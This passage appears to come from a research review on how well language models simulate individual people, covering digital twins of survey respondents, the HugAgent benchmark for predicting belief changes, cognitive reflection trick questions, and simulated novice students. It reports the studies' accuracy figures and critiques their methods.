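At Stanford University, Park and colleagues simulated the 1,052 adults they had interviewed. Their simulations appeared to work well, while Columbia's digital twins did not. The choice of score explains part of the difference, and also why Toubia and colleagues were optimistic about the Twin-2K-500 twins while Peng and colleagues were not. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original Twin-2K-500 evaluation, the language model reached 89.0 percent of people's own consistency, but the item mean (the average answer to each question) reached 92.6 percent.

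In Park and colleagues' data, the correlation depends heavily on whether it is computed across games or across people. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. Simulations based on a short self-description had a correlation of 0.57 with each person's choices across the five games, but the correlation across people within each game averaged only 0.02.

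But the score can't be the whole explanation. In the revised Stanford study, simulations based on both interviews and surveys distinguished well between people on the General Social Survey. Across people, the simulations' answers correlated with the participants' at 0.64 on questions with ordered answers and 0.76 on yes-or-no questions. The participants' own answers two weeks later correlated with their original ones at 0.76 and 0.88. These are latent correlations, which estimate the relationship between the attitudes behind the answer categories. They tend to be higher than the ordinary correlations that Columbia reported, but the gap from Columbia's average of 0.197 is too large for the type of correlation alone to explain.

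Stanford also used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The two teams simulated people with no model in common, so a direct comparison is impossible, but the Stanford results suggest that the model matters less than the information about each person. Given the same interviews and surveys, Opus 5.5 matched 72.8 percent of answers, about 4 points more than the 69.0 percent matched by the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B without fine-tuning. With only demographics, Opus 5.5 matched 60.4 percent, about 12 points less than it did with interviews and surveys.

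Park and colleagues also repeated Columbia's test of whether a simulation's answers are closer to the person's than to the model's default answers. Given only demographics, Opus 5.5 agreed with its own default answers 75 percent of the time and with the person 61 percent of the time, much as Columbia had found. Given interviews and surveys, it agreed with its default answers 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent of the time. The model and the score were the same in both cases, so the personal data must have reversed the result.

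Columbia's twins also had plenty of personal data, but it was less closely related to the questions. When Stanford's simulations predicted a General Social Survey answer, their personas usually included the person's answers to most of the other questions in the same survey. The researchers removed survey questions that closely duplicated an interview question, yet the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Columbia's studies asked about new topics, such as hiring algorithms, on which the personas often contained little relevant information.

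The economic games support this explanation. The people, the model and the personal data were the same as for the survey questions, but the correlation across people within each game was only about 0.11. Participants' choices two weeks later correlated at 0.44 with their first ones, so the choices were partly stable and could have been predicted better. The interviews and surveys apparently contained little information about how people would divide money.

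Ahn and colleagues found an equally sharp contrast in Twin-2K-500. In one task, people rated their own support for ten policies and estimated what share of the public supported each. The table gives percentages of the variance in deviations within each set of questions.

| Questions | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by earlier answer | Recovered by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
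| Estimated public support for the same policies | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| 29 other questions | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The model recovered 13.4 points on people's own policy views but only 0.4 points on the 29 other questions, although people's answers to both contained a similar amount of stable signal. A persona includes the person's party and ideology, which say a good deal about their support for a policy. They say less about how popular the person thinks the policy is, and the model did poorly there too. (The two policy tasks used different answer scales, which may also have contributed to the difference.)

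Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the relevance of facts matters more than their quantity. They measured how much each fact about a person reduces the uncertainty about that person's answer. About half of the predictive information came from a fifth of the facts. In two of the three surveys they analysed, though not in the one on religion, the models' accuracy followed the amount of information in the persona more closely than it followed the number of facts.

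The results therefore probably differ mainly because Stanford's personal data was closer to the questions being predicted. The Stanford study showed that a model can predict many of a person's survey answers from their interviews and related survey answers, while the Columbia study showed that hundreds of less closely related answers are a weak basis for predicting responses to something new.

### Missing information or unused information

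When a twin recovers almost nothing about a question, the persona may lack the relevant information or the model may fail to use it. Ahn and colleagues point out that their comparison of policy questions with other questions can't distinguish between these explanations. Party and ideology may be more informative about policy than about other topics, or a model may be better at applying them to policy because it has read so much about politics.

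The ridge regression suggests that the language models leave some information unused, but it learned from other people's answers which records matter for each question. A language model has to infer without such examples how, for instance, a person's need to feel unique relates to their view of online advertising. It may fail to use information in the persona because it hasn't learned how that information relates to the question.

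*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of information more directly by having GPT-4 and three open models complete a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users. Adding a user's posts to the prompt didn't consistently improve the answers, and for people with very high or low trait scores, the predictions often stayed near the middle. Given the person's trait scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 turned them into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so it could use information that matched the questionnaire directly. The experiment doesn't show whether the posts contained too little about personality or the models overlooked what was there, and all four models are now old.

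Park and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment gives the clearest sign of unused information. Training raised accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, even though the model was given the same interviews and surveys before and after. Learning the typical answer to each question can't explain much of this gain, because the same training with only demographics reached just 62.2 percent. The untuned model must have had useful information about people that it failed to use in predicting their answers to those survey questions. It is unknown whether the same is true of the 29 Twin-2K-500 questions, because Ahn and colleagues report the ridge regression only for all 49 questions together. Its success may have come mostly from the policy questions, where the language model also did best.

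## HugAgent: predicting how one person's beliefs change

The digital twins from Columbia and Stanford only had to reproduce what a person thinks at one moment. HugAgent, a benchmark for adapting models from the average person to an individual, also tests how well they predict changes in that individual's opinion and reasons. Li and colleagues, a team based mainly at MIT, presented it in 2025. In their 2026 revision, models inferred people's existing beliefs fairly well but struggled to predict how new information would change them.

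### Beliefs and updates

Li and colleagues write a person's stance and reason weights at time t as a pair:

b_t = (s_t, w_t)

The stance s_t runs from 1 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). For the weights w_t, people rate each reason from 1 (no impact) to 5 (a very large impact). New evidence e turns the old belief into a new one:

b_{t+1} = U(b_t, e)

The function U stands for however the person responds to evidence.

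Suppose the two neighbours who both rate street cameras at 7 hear about the two-day limit on footage. In a simple version of U, each point of weight on privacy adds half a point to a neighbour's support, and each point of weight on crime subtracts half a point.

| | Stance before | Weight on privacy | Weight on crime | Change | Stance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 × (1 − 5) = −2 | 5 |
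| Second neighbour | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 × (4 − 2) = +1 | 8 |

The weights can change too. The second neighbour might now worry less about privacy and lower that weight from 4 to 2. HugAgent also tests whether models can predict this change.

The rule in this example is invented, and nobody knows the real U for any participant. Li and colleagues discuss Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, but only as an ideal to compare people against. A model therefore has to use what someone has said to infer how they respond to evidence. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) instead builds Bayesian updating into the simulation. Each simulated person has a small network of related beliefs, 3.45 on average. A language model breaks a persuasive message into separate points, and a Bayesian rule uses them to update the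 network. Researchers can then trace why the simulated person changed their mind, but a real person may not follow the same rule.

### From a questionnaire and an interview to 1,742 test items

HugAgent covers universal healthcare, public surveillance cameras, and upzoning, which allows taller or denser housing in a neighbourhood. In a questionnaire, participants recruited through the website Prolific described their background, gave their stance on a policy and rated the importance of 10 to 13 reasons. They then considered hypothetical changes. For cameras, these included a 48-hour limit on footage and control by the local community. For healthcare, the policy saved the household $3,000 a year in one scenario and covered only essential services in another. After each scenario, participants gave their stance again and re-rated a few relevant reasons.

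A chatbot called TraceYourThinking then interviewed them. Participants could type or think aloud into a microphone, and could revise any answer before submitting. The chatbot started with open questions and picked out concepts from the replies, such as safety or rent. It connected these concepts in a graph whose arrows show which ones the person thinks influence others. Once it had found at least three central concepts, it asked more targeted questions, such as whether safety increases or decreases support for upzoning.

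These graphs can contain mistakes. In one example transcript, a homeowner opposes upzoning because they expect poorer residents to bring crime. The chatbot apparently mistook "Negative Effect" for one of the homeowner's concepts and asked whether small changes in it would alter support for upzoning. The homeowner replied that it's called a negative effect because it affects people in a bad way.

More than 120 people took part, and Li and colleagues kept 54. They excluded people who repeated themselves persistently, gave very short answers, mostly disputed the task or mentioned fewer than five distinct concepts. These exclusions made the data cleaner but favoured people who explain themselves readily, so the results may not hold for those who don't.

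The answers provided 1,742 test items for two tasks. Of these, 356 test belief-state inference, in which the model reads a person's background and part of their interview, then predicts whether they think a given factor increases or decreases support for the policy. One item is about the effect of more accurate technology on support for cameras. The task is narrower than the formal definition of a belief, because the model doesn't have to predict the stance or the size of any weight. The correct answers also depend on a language model, which writes the questions and interprets what the person said in a hidden part of the interview.

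The other 1,386 items test belief updates. The model predicts either the person's new stance after a hypothetical change or their new rating of one reason. The ratings alone don't always show which way a person's views will shift. The zoning questionnaire asks how much a reason matters regardless of whether its effect is good or bad, so someone who gives property values a 5 might expect them to rise or to fall, and the model has to work out which from the interview.

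The 2025 version also included 50 artificial people whose beliefs changed according to rules the researchers had written. GPT-4o predicted 58.6 percent of their updates correctly, compared with 63.1 percent for real people, so removing human inconsistency didn't make the task easier.

### Models compared with people's own second answers

For inference, accuracy is the share of correct answers. For updates, a prediction is correct if it is within two points on the ten-point stance scale or one point on the five-point reason scale. These margins are generous, since a prediction of 3 for a reason is correct if the person answered 2, 3 or 4. The benchmark therefore also reports the average error, with all answers converted to a five-point scale.

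| | Inferring a belief | Predicting an update | Average error on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 67.6% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 73.4% | 67.1% | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% | 1.29 |
| Qwen-plus | 77.6% | 58.9% | 1.40 |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% | 2.54 as published |
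| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% | 1.88 |

The best model on each task was behind people's own consistency, by 7 points on inference and 17 points on updates. Qwen-plus was the best at inference but one of the weaker models at updates, so a model can be good at inferring what someone thinks now and still be worse than others at predicting how they will react. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

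To see how much the results depended on who took part, Li and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from the 54 participants, with repeats allowed. The 95 percent interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5's update accuracy ran from 64.4 to 72.7 percent, well below the human interval of 80.9 to 90.4. The human and model intervals overlapped on inference, so that gap, which was smaller, is less certain. Accuracy also varied greatly between participants, with Claude's update accuracy at 33 percent for one and 90 percent for another.

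The human figures come from only 13 people. Eighteen of the 54 participants answered again after 14 days, and Li and colleagues dropped five whose demographic answers were inconsistent. An earlier version kept only ten people and put human accuracy at 83.1 percent on inference and 88.2 percent on updates. People who return for a second session and describe themselves consistently may be more careful than the rest, which would make the human figures too high, but this is unlikely to explain all of a 17-point gap.

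The tolerance also makes the models look more accurate. When predictions had to match exactly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right only 27.4 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 35.7 percent.

All the models predicted new stances more accurately than new reason ratings, which were the part of the task meant to test reasoning. Claude's accuracy was 75.1 percent for stances and 67.4 percent for reasons, and Qwen2.5-32B's was 72.3 and 54.8 percent. The scoring doesn't explain this gap, because it should have made the reason ratings easier. If answers were spread evenly, random guesses would be correct 52 percent of the time for reasons and 44 percent for stances.

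### Whether a belief changes, and which way

HugAgent scores the direction of stance changes in two steps. Change detection is the share of cases in which the model correctly predicts whether the stance will change at all. Direction inference covers only the cases in which both the person's stance and the model's prediction changed, and measures how often they moved the same way. The final score is

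0.3 × change detection + 0.7 × direction inference

Averaged over the three topics, people's second answers scored 83 percent on change detection and 92 percent on direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 57 and 94 percent. Other models also did much better on direction than on change detection, so Li and colleagues call for better-calibrated change detection, not just more context.

The models' change detection looks even weaker next to a predictor that always gives the most common answer, which had a final score of 17.9 percent. A predictor that never predicted a change would get this score if it earned nothing for direction and was right in the first step 59.8 percent of the time (0.3 × 59.8 = 17.9). If so, about 60 percent of the stances stayed the same, and always predicting "no change" would do at least as well at this step as Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The published percentages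 suggest that this test used fewer than 100 cases, so the difference is too small to say that the models did worse.

The high scores for direction may also be weak evidence that a model understands the individual. If a scenario lowers someone's rent or saves their household $3,000, most people who change their stance will become more supportive, and a model can predict that from the scenario alone. Scenarios that could move two people in opposite directions, like the limit on footage, are a better test.

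HugAgent's participants only said how a hypothetical change would affect them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recorded people's opinions before and after they received new information. 391 UK adults rated statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale. For each topic, they then read three Reddit comments and rated the statement again. Six models predicted each person's second rating from their first rating, demographics, personality scores and the comments they had read.

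People kept their original rating much more often than the models predicted, but when they did change it, they tended to change it by more than the models predicted. If HugAgent's models err in the same way, they predict small changes for people who wouldn't change their minds. Pohl and colleagues suggest that a model trained to follow instructions may treat the mention of a possible change as a cue to make one, though they didn't test this.

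Some models also reacted to wording that made little difference to people. Half the participants saw a statement in favour of basic income and half saw one against it. People's support fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Gemini 3 Flash lowered its simulated support by 0.54 points after the favourable statement and by 0.05 after the unfavourable one. The first drop is too large and the second too small, so the errors partly cancel and a check of the overall average would partly hide the problem.

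### What the personal context contributes

Li and colleagues tested whether the models used information about the individual by changing the context the models received. Here are the results for GPT-4o.

| Context given to GPT-4o | Inferring a belief | Predicting an update | Average error on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% | 1.29 |
| Same person, another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% | 1.62 |
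| Another person, same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% | 1.93 |
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% | 1.70 |

Giving GPT-4o another person's interview on the same topic helped no more than giving it no interview, and it increased the average error. The model's success therefore depended on having the right person's information, not merely on picking up what people generally say about cameras or healthcare. The shuffled predictions for Columbia's twins showed the same dependence.

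The size of the benefit is harder to judge. Personal context raises update accuracy by 23 points over the demographics-only result, which Li and colleagues treat as the population prior, meaning what the model would predict from knowledge of people in general. But GPT-4o with demographics alone did worse than random guessing, which scored 43.1 percent, so its result is a poor stand-in for knowledge of the population.

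GPT-4o had a smaller average error than random guessing but was less often within one point of the person's rating, probably because people gave many extreme ratings and GPT-4o guessed too close to the middle. On a five-point scale, a random guess has a 60 percent chance of falling within one point of a 2, 3 or 4, but only a 40 percent chance for a 1 or 5. Random guessing's overall score of 43.1 percent therefore suggests that 1s and 5s were common. A model that always predicts 3 would be two points off on each of these, which is outside the tolerance, but it would never make the three- or four-point errors that random guessing can.

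Always predicting the most common answer gives a better estimate of how accurate predictions can be from population knowledge alone. This method scored 58.2 percent on updates, the same as GPT-5-mini and within a point of several Qwen models. GPT-4o with full personal context was 5 points better, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 10 points better. Like the item mean, this predictor has the advantage of using other people's answers. Even so, a score near 60 percent is not evidence that a model understands the individual.

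The published average error for always guessing the most common answer, 2.54 points, is much larger than the models' but can't be right. If 58.2 percent of predictions are within one point and the rest are off by the maximum of four, the average error is at most 2.25. The revision lowered the error for random guessing from 3.89 in the 2025 version to 1.88, but left the 2.54 unchanged. Guessing the most common answer may well produce larger errors than the models do, but this figure isn't evidence of that. It does fail to predict the direction of change, but only because it never predicts a change.

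### Matching topics or missing a starting point

GPT-4o's update accuracy fell from 63.1 to 44.6 percent, barely above random guessing, when the context it received about a person came from a different topic. Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 59.0 to 33.1 percent, almost the same as with demographics alone. Li and colleagues had expected people's ways of reasoning to carry over partly from one topic to another. They conclude that the models match a question to related things the person said about the same topic, without modelling how that person reasons in general.

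The results fit this conclusion, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that the models lacked the person's starting point. The full context included survey answers as well as the interview, so replacing it with context from another topic may have removed the person's original stance and reason ratings. A model that isn't told whether someone started at 2 or 9 will usually mispredict where they end up, even if it can predict perfectly how they respond to evidence.

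Pohl and colleagues' experiment shows how much it matters to give models people's real first ratings. With those ratings, five of the six models showed no significant tendency to predict second ratings that were too high or too low. When the models had to estimate the first ratings from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six showed such a bias. Removing the demographics and personality scores while keeping the real first ratings made no consistent difference in the three models tested.

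However, knowing the starting point was not enough to make the predictions accurate for individuals. GPT-5-mini's average bias was only 0.01 points because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, but its typical error was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, the second largest of the six.

A fairer cross-topic test would give the model the person's stance and reason ratings on cameras, then add either their healthcare interview or a stranger's. If the person's own interview improved the predictions more, the model would be using something about the person from the healthcare interview to predict their views on cameras. If it didn't, the interview would not have helped, and a missing starting point could not be the reason.

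The other explanation is that people may not reason consistently across topics. Yao, Hwang and colleagues found that a general values questionnaire only weakly predicted which values people put first in a concrete situation. If someone's views on healthcare are only weakly related to how they would react to a limit on camera footage, even a perfect model couldn't reliably predict one from the other. The retest doesn't settle this, because it measures consistency on the same questions, not across topics.

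The homeowner who opposes upzoning shows both possibilities. Their concern about crime carries over, since they support cameras as a way to prevent it. But they also say the government should be involved in as little as possible, and a model that applied this principle to cameras would predict that they oppose them. The homeowner makes an exception for the police. To predict their stance correctly, a model would have to account for whether preventing crime or limiting government matters more to the homeowner when the two conflict.

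Li and colleagues also report results for four individuals to show that transfer between topics is possible. GPT-4o's update accuracy for these four averaged 49 percent with context from another topic and 24 percent with no personal context. Across all participants, context from another topic raised accuracy by only 5 points, so the four are not typical. For one of them, accuracy was 30 percent with or without that context, although Li and colleagues say the context always helps. The examples show that some people's views can carry over between topics, but not how common this is.

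### Why a longer interview can make updates worse

Giving the models more of the interview helped them infer beliefs but slightly reduced their accuracy at predicting belief updates. The table shows their average accuracy when given 5, 10 or more than 20 questions and answers.

| | Inference: 5 | 10 | 20+ | Updates: 5 | 10 | 20+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 70.7% | 74.7% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
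| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.9% | 65.4% | 70.0% | 62.6% | 62.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.8% | 73.0% | 77.2% | 61.8% | 60.7% | 59.0% |

Update accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points, but it fell in all three models. A longer interview is more likely to contain a direct answer to an inference question, such as what the person thinks about safety and upzoning. Why a longer interview would make updates harder to predict is less clear.

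Li and colleagues first suggested that the extra text overloads the models with noise. They later tested this with a version of Qwen-plus and 23 participants' belief updates about surveillance. When they kept the first seven questions and answers but replaced the rest with unrelated text about the weather, accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the first seven. It also fell when they moved those seven to the end of the interview and showed the model only part of it.

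Irrelevant text did no damage, so length alone can't be the problem. Most of the useful information was in the early answers to open questions about whether people support a policy and why. This fits the idea that the models depend heavily on a person's starting position. The later questions focus on narrower links between concepts, and some, like the one about "Negative Effect", make little sense. A model may give these answers too much weight because they look relevant. In surveillance and healthcare, longer interviews also made the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

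### Whether stated reasons explain a change

HugAgent treats people's own accounts of their reasons as correct, but its method may encourage them to rationalise. The questionnaire supplies a list of reasons, so participants have to rate considerations they may never have thought about. Participants can also take the chatbot's questions about "support for upzoning" as questions about other people. When it asked the homeowner how low-income people relate to that support, the homeowner first said that such people would naturally be in favour, then said that existing residents like themselves would oppose it out of concern for safety. Only the second part gives the homeowner's own reason, and a model has to separate it from the first.

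Pohl and colleagues also studied reasons by asking participants to rank the three comments they had read by how convincing they were, then having six models predict those rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Each model's average was between −0.04 and 0.02, so the models predicted a particular person's ranking about as well as random guessing would. The models also tended to rank the same comments highly for everyone, even though participants disagreed with one another.

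A model can therefore roughly predict someone's new opinion but fail to predict what they found persuasive. But the participants ranked each set of comments only once, so nobody knows how consistent their rankings were. If people would order the comments differently a week later, part of the models' failure is unavoidable. The rankings are also self-reports, and the comment someone calls the most convincing may not be the one that changed their mind.

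Stated reasons could help predict a person's behaviour even if they are rationalisations. One could test this by comparing people who start with the same stance on cameras but rate privacy differently. If those who care more about privacy become more supportive after the limit on footage, their ratings help predict how they respond to evidence, whether or not privacy caused their original opinion. HugAgent's questionnaire collects the necessary answers. However, people who have just said that privacy matters to them may adjust their next answer to appear consistent. A stronger test would be to ask people for their reasons and measure their support again months later, after a city had changed its rules.

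## Reflection tests: reproducing a person's reasoning errors

People may rationalise when an interviewer asks for their reasons, but a wrong answer to a well-chosen puzzle can show how they reasoned. In one puzzle, a hole measures 3 feet in every direction, and people have to give the volume of dirt inside it in cubic feet. Many multiply the three dimensions and answer 27, but a hole contains no dirt.

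The question comes from a cognitive reflection test, which measures people's tendency to question the first answer that occurs to them. Each item has a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, called the intuitive lure. Someone who answers 27 has almost certainly multiplied without considering that a hole is empty. Someone who answers 9 has probably added the numbers, a different mistake that also scores zero. A simulation of someone who answers 27 should therefore answer 27 too, because any other wrong answer would match the person's score but not their reasoning. A correct answer is weaker evidence of how someone reasoned, because they may have heard the puzzle before.

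*The Behavioural Reflection Test* (Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that scores on these tests predict performance on other reasoning tasks better than intelligence alone does. On Twitter, people with higher scores shared fewer links to misleading sources. Critics object that the tests partly measure skill with numbers, so a low score doesn't always mean someone is unreflective.

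### Personas with assigned levels of reflection

*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reproduce these errors by comparing simulations with 473 adults in the UK and the US. The adults answered four well-known trick questions, including the one about the hole, and four less familiar ones. On the hole question, 48 percent of answers were the lure, 34 percent were correct and 19 percent were something else. Many participants had seen the well-known questions before, so the researchers estimated how people would have answered them for the first time. This raised the average share of lures on those questions from 23 to 33 percent.

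Seven simulation runs each used 471 personas. The prompts gave each persona's demographics, Big Five personality traits, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys demanding thought) and a reflection level from 0 to 4. Four runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of them with the real participants' profiles. The other runs used invented profiles with similar relationships between the traits.

The models reproduced the questionnaire traits well. The assigned scores explained 74 to 96 percent of the variation in the personas' questionnaire scores, depending on the run and the trait. However, a persona with a high assigned need for cognition only has to agree with statements about enjoying thinking, which is little more than repeating the prompt. The trick questions test whether the model can reason in keeping with the description, because a reflection level of 0 doesn't specify an answer such as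 27.

In the four Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs, every persona answered all eight trick questions correctly, whatever its assigned level. In the other three runs, 49 to 85 percent of personas got full marks on each set of four questions, compared with under 10 percent of people. The table gives the share of answers that were lures.

| | Well-known questions | Less familiar questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33.3% | 41.1% |
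| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.3% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10.3% | 13.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all four runs | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern. It gave lures as often as people did on the well-known questions, and in both sets the questions that drew the most and the fewest lures were the same as for people. But about half its personas made no mistakes, so the others must have given the lure on roughly two thirds of the well-known questions. Only 20 percent of its personas got two or three of these four questions right, compared with 73 percent of people. Some synthetic polls also match the human average but make the simulated population too polarised.

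The exact match in the average may also be partly luck. In a smaller run with the same model and settings, only 20.8 percent of answers to the well-known questions were lures. That run used different personas, who answered the trick questions first instead of after two writing tasks.

People's scores on the two sets of questions correlated at only 0.36, while the personas' scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 in the three runs that produced lures. Someone who falls for the hole question may well get another puzzle right, but the models seem to have made each persona either good or bad at trick questions in general. The test format may have encouraged this, because the model received all the questions in a single prompt.

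### Thinking longer can produce more human errors

Weatherhead and colleagues also gave the trick questions to several models, using the same 150 personas each time. The models had different thinking settings, which control whether a model reasons at length before it answers. The table shows the share of answers that were lures across all eight questions.

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
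| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.0% |

More thinking can make a model better at imitating people who don't think enough, possibly because the model first works out both the correct answer and the lure, then predicts which one the persona would give. Without that step, it may just answer the question. Thinking isn't always enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave only one lure in 2,400 answers across both settings. Some models also don't need much of it. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave lures 21.3 percent of the time with its thinking set to minimal.

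Claude Fable 5, which was run only on the trick questions, came closest to the overall human rate of lure answers. It gave the lure in 36.2 percent of its answers, compared with an average of 37.2 percent for people across the two sets. A highly capable model can therefore make these mistakes about as often as people do. The overall rate doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 spread the mistakes realistically across personas, which Claude Sonnet 5 failed to do.

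### Written decisions

The participants and personas also wrote about what they would do in two situations. In one, they have paid a non-refundable deposit for a friend's birthday dinner at a restaurant that professional critics praised, and then another friend forwards alarming customer reviews. In the other, their doctor has prescribed a medicine that a popular health influencer warns against. Neither situation has a correct answer, so a model can't fail merely because it solves puzzles too well. Three language models coded each response for the presence of 15 behaviours, such as consulting official sources or expressing worry.

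In each run, 8 to 11 of these behaviours were at least 20 percentage points more common among personas than among people.

| | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks hygiene or official records | 14% | 90% | 46% | 72% | 89–92% |
| Consults regulators, journals or official guidance | 30% | 70% | 76% | 92% | 78–81% |
| Worries about the medicine | 56% | 96% | 86% | 98% | 96–99% |
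| Acts on the influencer's claim without doubting it | 16% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6% | 0–0.4% |

The last row shows that one rarer behaviour nearly disappeared, although Weatherhead and colleagues emphasise that the models overproduced common behaviours and almost never underproduced them. The study's threshold for a large difference was 20 points, so it could not detect the loss of a behaviour found in 16 percent of people. People who behave this way matter to a health agency that wants to know how the public will respond to misinformation, but a simulation would contain almost none of them.

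The assigned level affected the written decisions, even for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers to the trick questions had not varied with it. Depending on the run, 57 to 78 percent of personas at the lowest level consulted regulators or official guidance, compared with 84 to 100 percent at the highest. Among people, the share ranged only from 23 to 34 percent across the levels. Even the personas described as least reflective therefore consulted these sources more often than the most reflective people did.

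The simulations also got some of the differences between more and less reflective people wrong. People who did better on the less familiar trick questions were more likely to ask friends or family about the medicine, but in five of the seven runs, personas with higher assigned levels were less likely to do so. In all three runs with varying test scores, personas with higher scores were more likely to check the sources cited in the influencer's video, although people's scores didn't predict this.

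Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that the models may be acting out a stereotype of a reflective person, or may be recommending authoritative sources as a helpful assistant would, whatever the persona. They note that the differences between levels are evidence against a constant assistant default. Both explanations could still be true if the assistant's habits make every persona cautious and the stereotype makes some more cautious than others.

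### Thinking aloud like a novice

Short answers show only the conclusion of someone's reasoning. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems. For each of 630 utterances, GPT-4.1 received the student's previous utterance and wrote what a novice might say next. In a second version, it also received the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutoring software's feedback.

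The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The model's continuations had an average similarity of 0.16 to what the student said next, or 0.19 when the model had the extra context. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students' remarks on the same step would be.

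The comparison with the preceding context is more informative. The model's continuations were closer to the context than the students' were, by 0.22 in the first version and 0.44 in the second. Borchers and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is too coherent. Its continuations were also much longer, and the two findings are not independent, because a long reply that restates the problem will naturally resemble the context. In one example, a student said only "Two atoms", and the model responded with a step-by-step solution.

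GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. It put their average chance of getting the next step right at 69 percent, or 83 percent with more context, but they succeeded only about 36 percent of the time. Asking for a probability caused part of this overestimate. When the model had to answer yes or no, it predicted success 42 percent of the time with the shorter context and 56 percent with the longer one. But it could barely tell which steps a student would get right. Given a step that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, it would rate the first higher only 53 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

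Borchers and colleagues found the same general patterns with a second, smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B. They deliberately used minimal prompts that didn't describe how novices talk, so the results show what these models do by default. More detailed instructions might make the reasoning shorter and less polished.

### Can a model set aside what it knows?

These failures have two possible explanations. One is that a model can't suppress its knowledge. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that models cannot "unknow" what they have learned, so expert knowledge shapes their reasoning even when they play a beginner. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explores changing what the model knows instead of relying on a prompt. The other explanation is that the model could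 produce the error, but ordinary prompts don't elicit it.

On the hole question, the second explanation is more convincing. A teacher who knows that holes are empty can still predict that a particular pupil will say 27, and Claude Fable 5's results show that a model can do something similar. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave some lure answers when Weatherhead and colleagues added a line saying that plausible wrong answers were correct role performance. Among 100 personas with low reflection levels, the share of lures rose from zero to 10.2 percent, and half the personas gave at least one. Changing the temperature had no effect. The added line only partly solved the problem, because 10.2 percent is still far below the human average.

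It is harder to keep up an error throughout a conversation. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, studied simulated students who had given a wrong answer because of a particular misconception. A student might work out 82 − 25 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 63. Advice about borrowing from the tens column should help this student, while advice about a different mistake shouldn't. The researchers measured how often the simulated student switched to the correct answer after each kind of feedback:

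score = rate after relevant advice − average of the rates after irrelevant advice and after "that's wrong"

With a basic prompt on arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched 91 percent of the time after relevant advice, 89 percent after irrelevant advice and 73 percent after merely being told that the answer was wrong. Its score was therefore 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2 = 0.10. The other models also scored close to zero. Any correction seems to have prompted the models to solve the problem properly.

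The prompts gave the models the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made the task harder. Training on examples of the desired behaviour raised the score by as much as 0.56, so the models could learn to respond selectively. However, another language model wrote those examples, and the study didn't measure how real students respond to the same feedback. They may also correct themselves when told only that they are wrong.

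*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) provides further evidence from conversations between teachers and simulated children. The researchers replayed moments when a simulated child had shown more knowledge than its profile allowed. When GPT-5.3-chat saw only the teacher's last question about subtraction, it also showed too much knowledge 62 percent of the time. When it saw the preceding conversation as well, it did so 70 to 90 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers presented that conversation.

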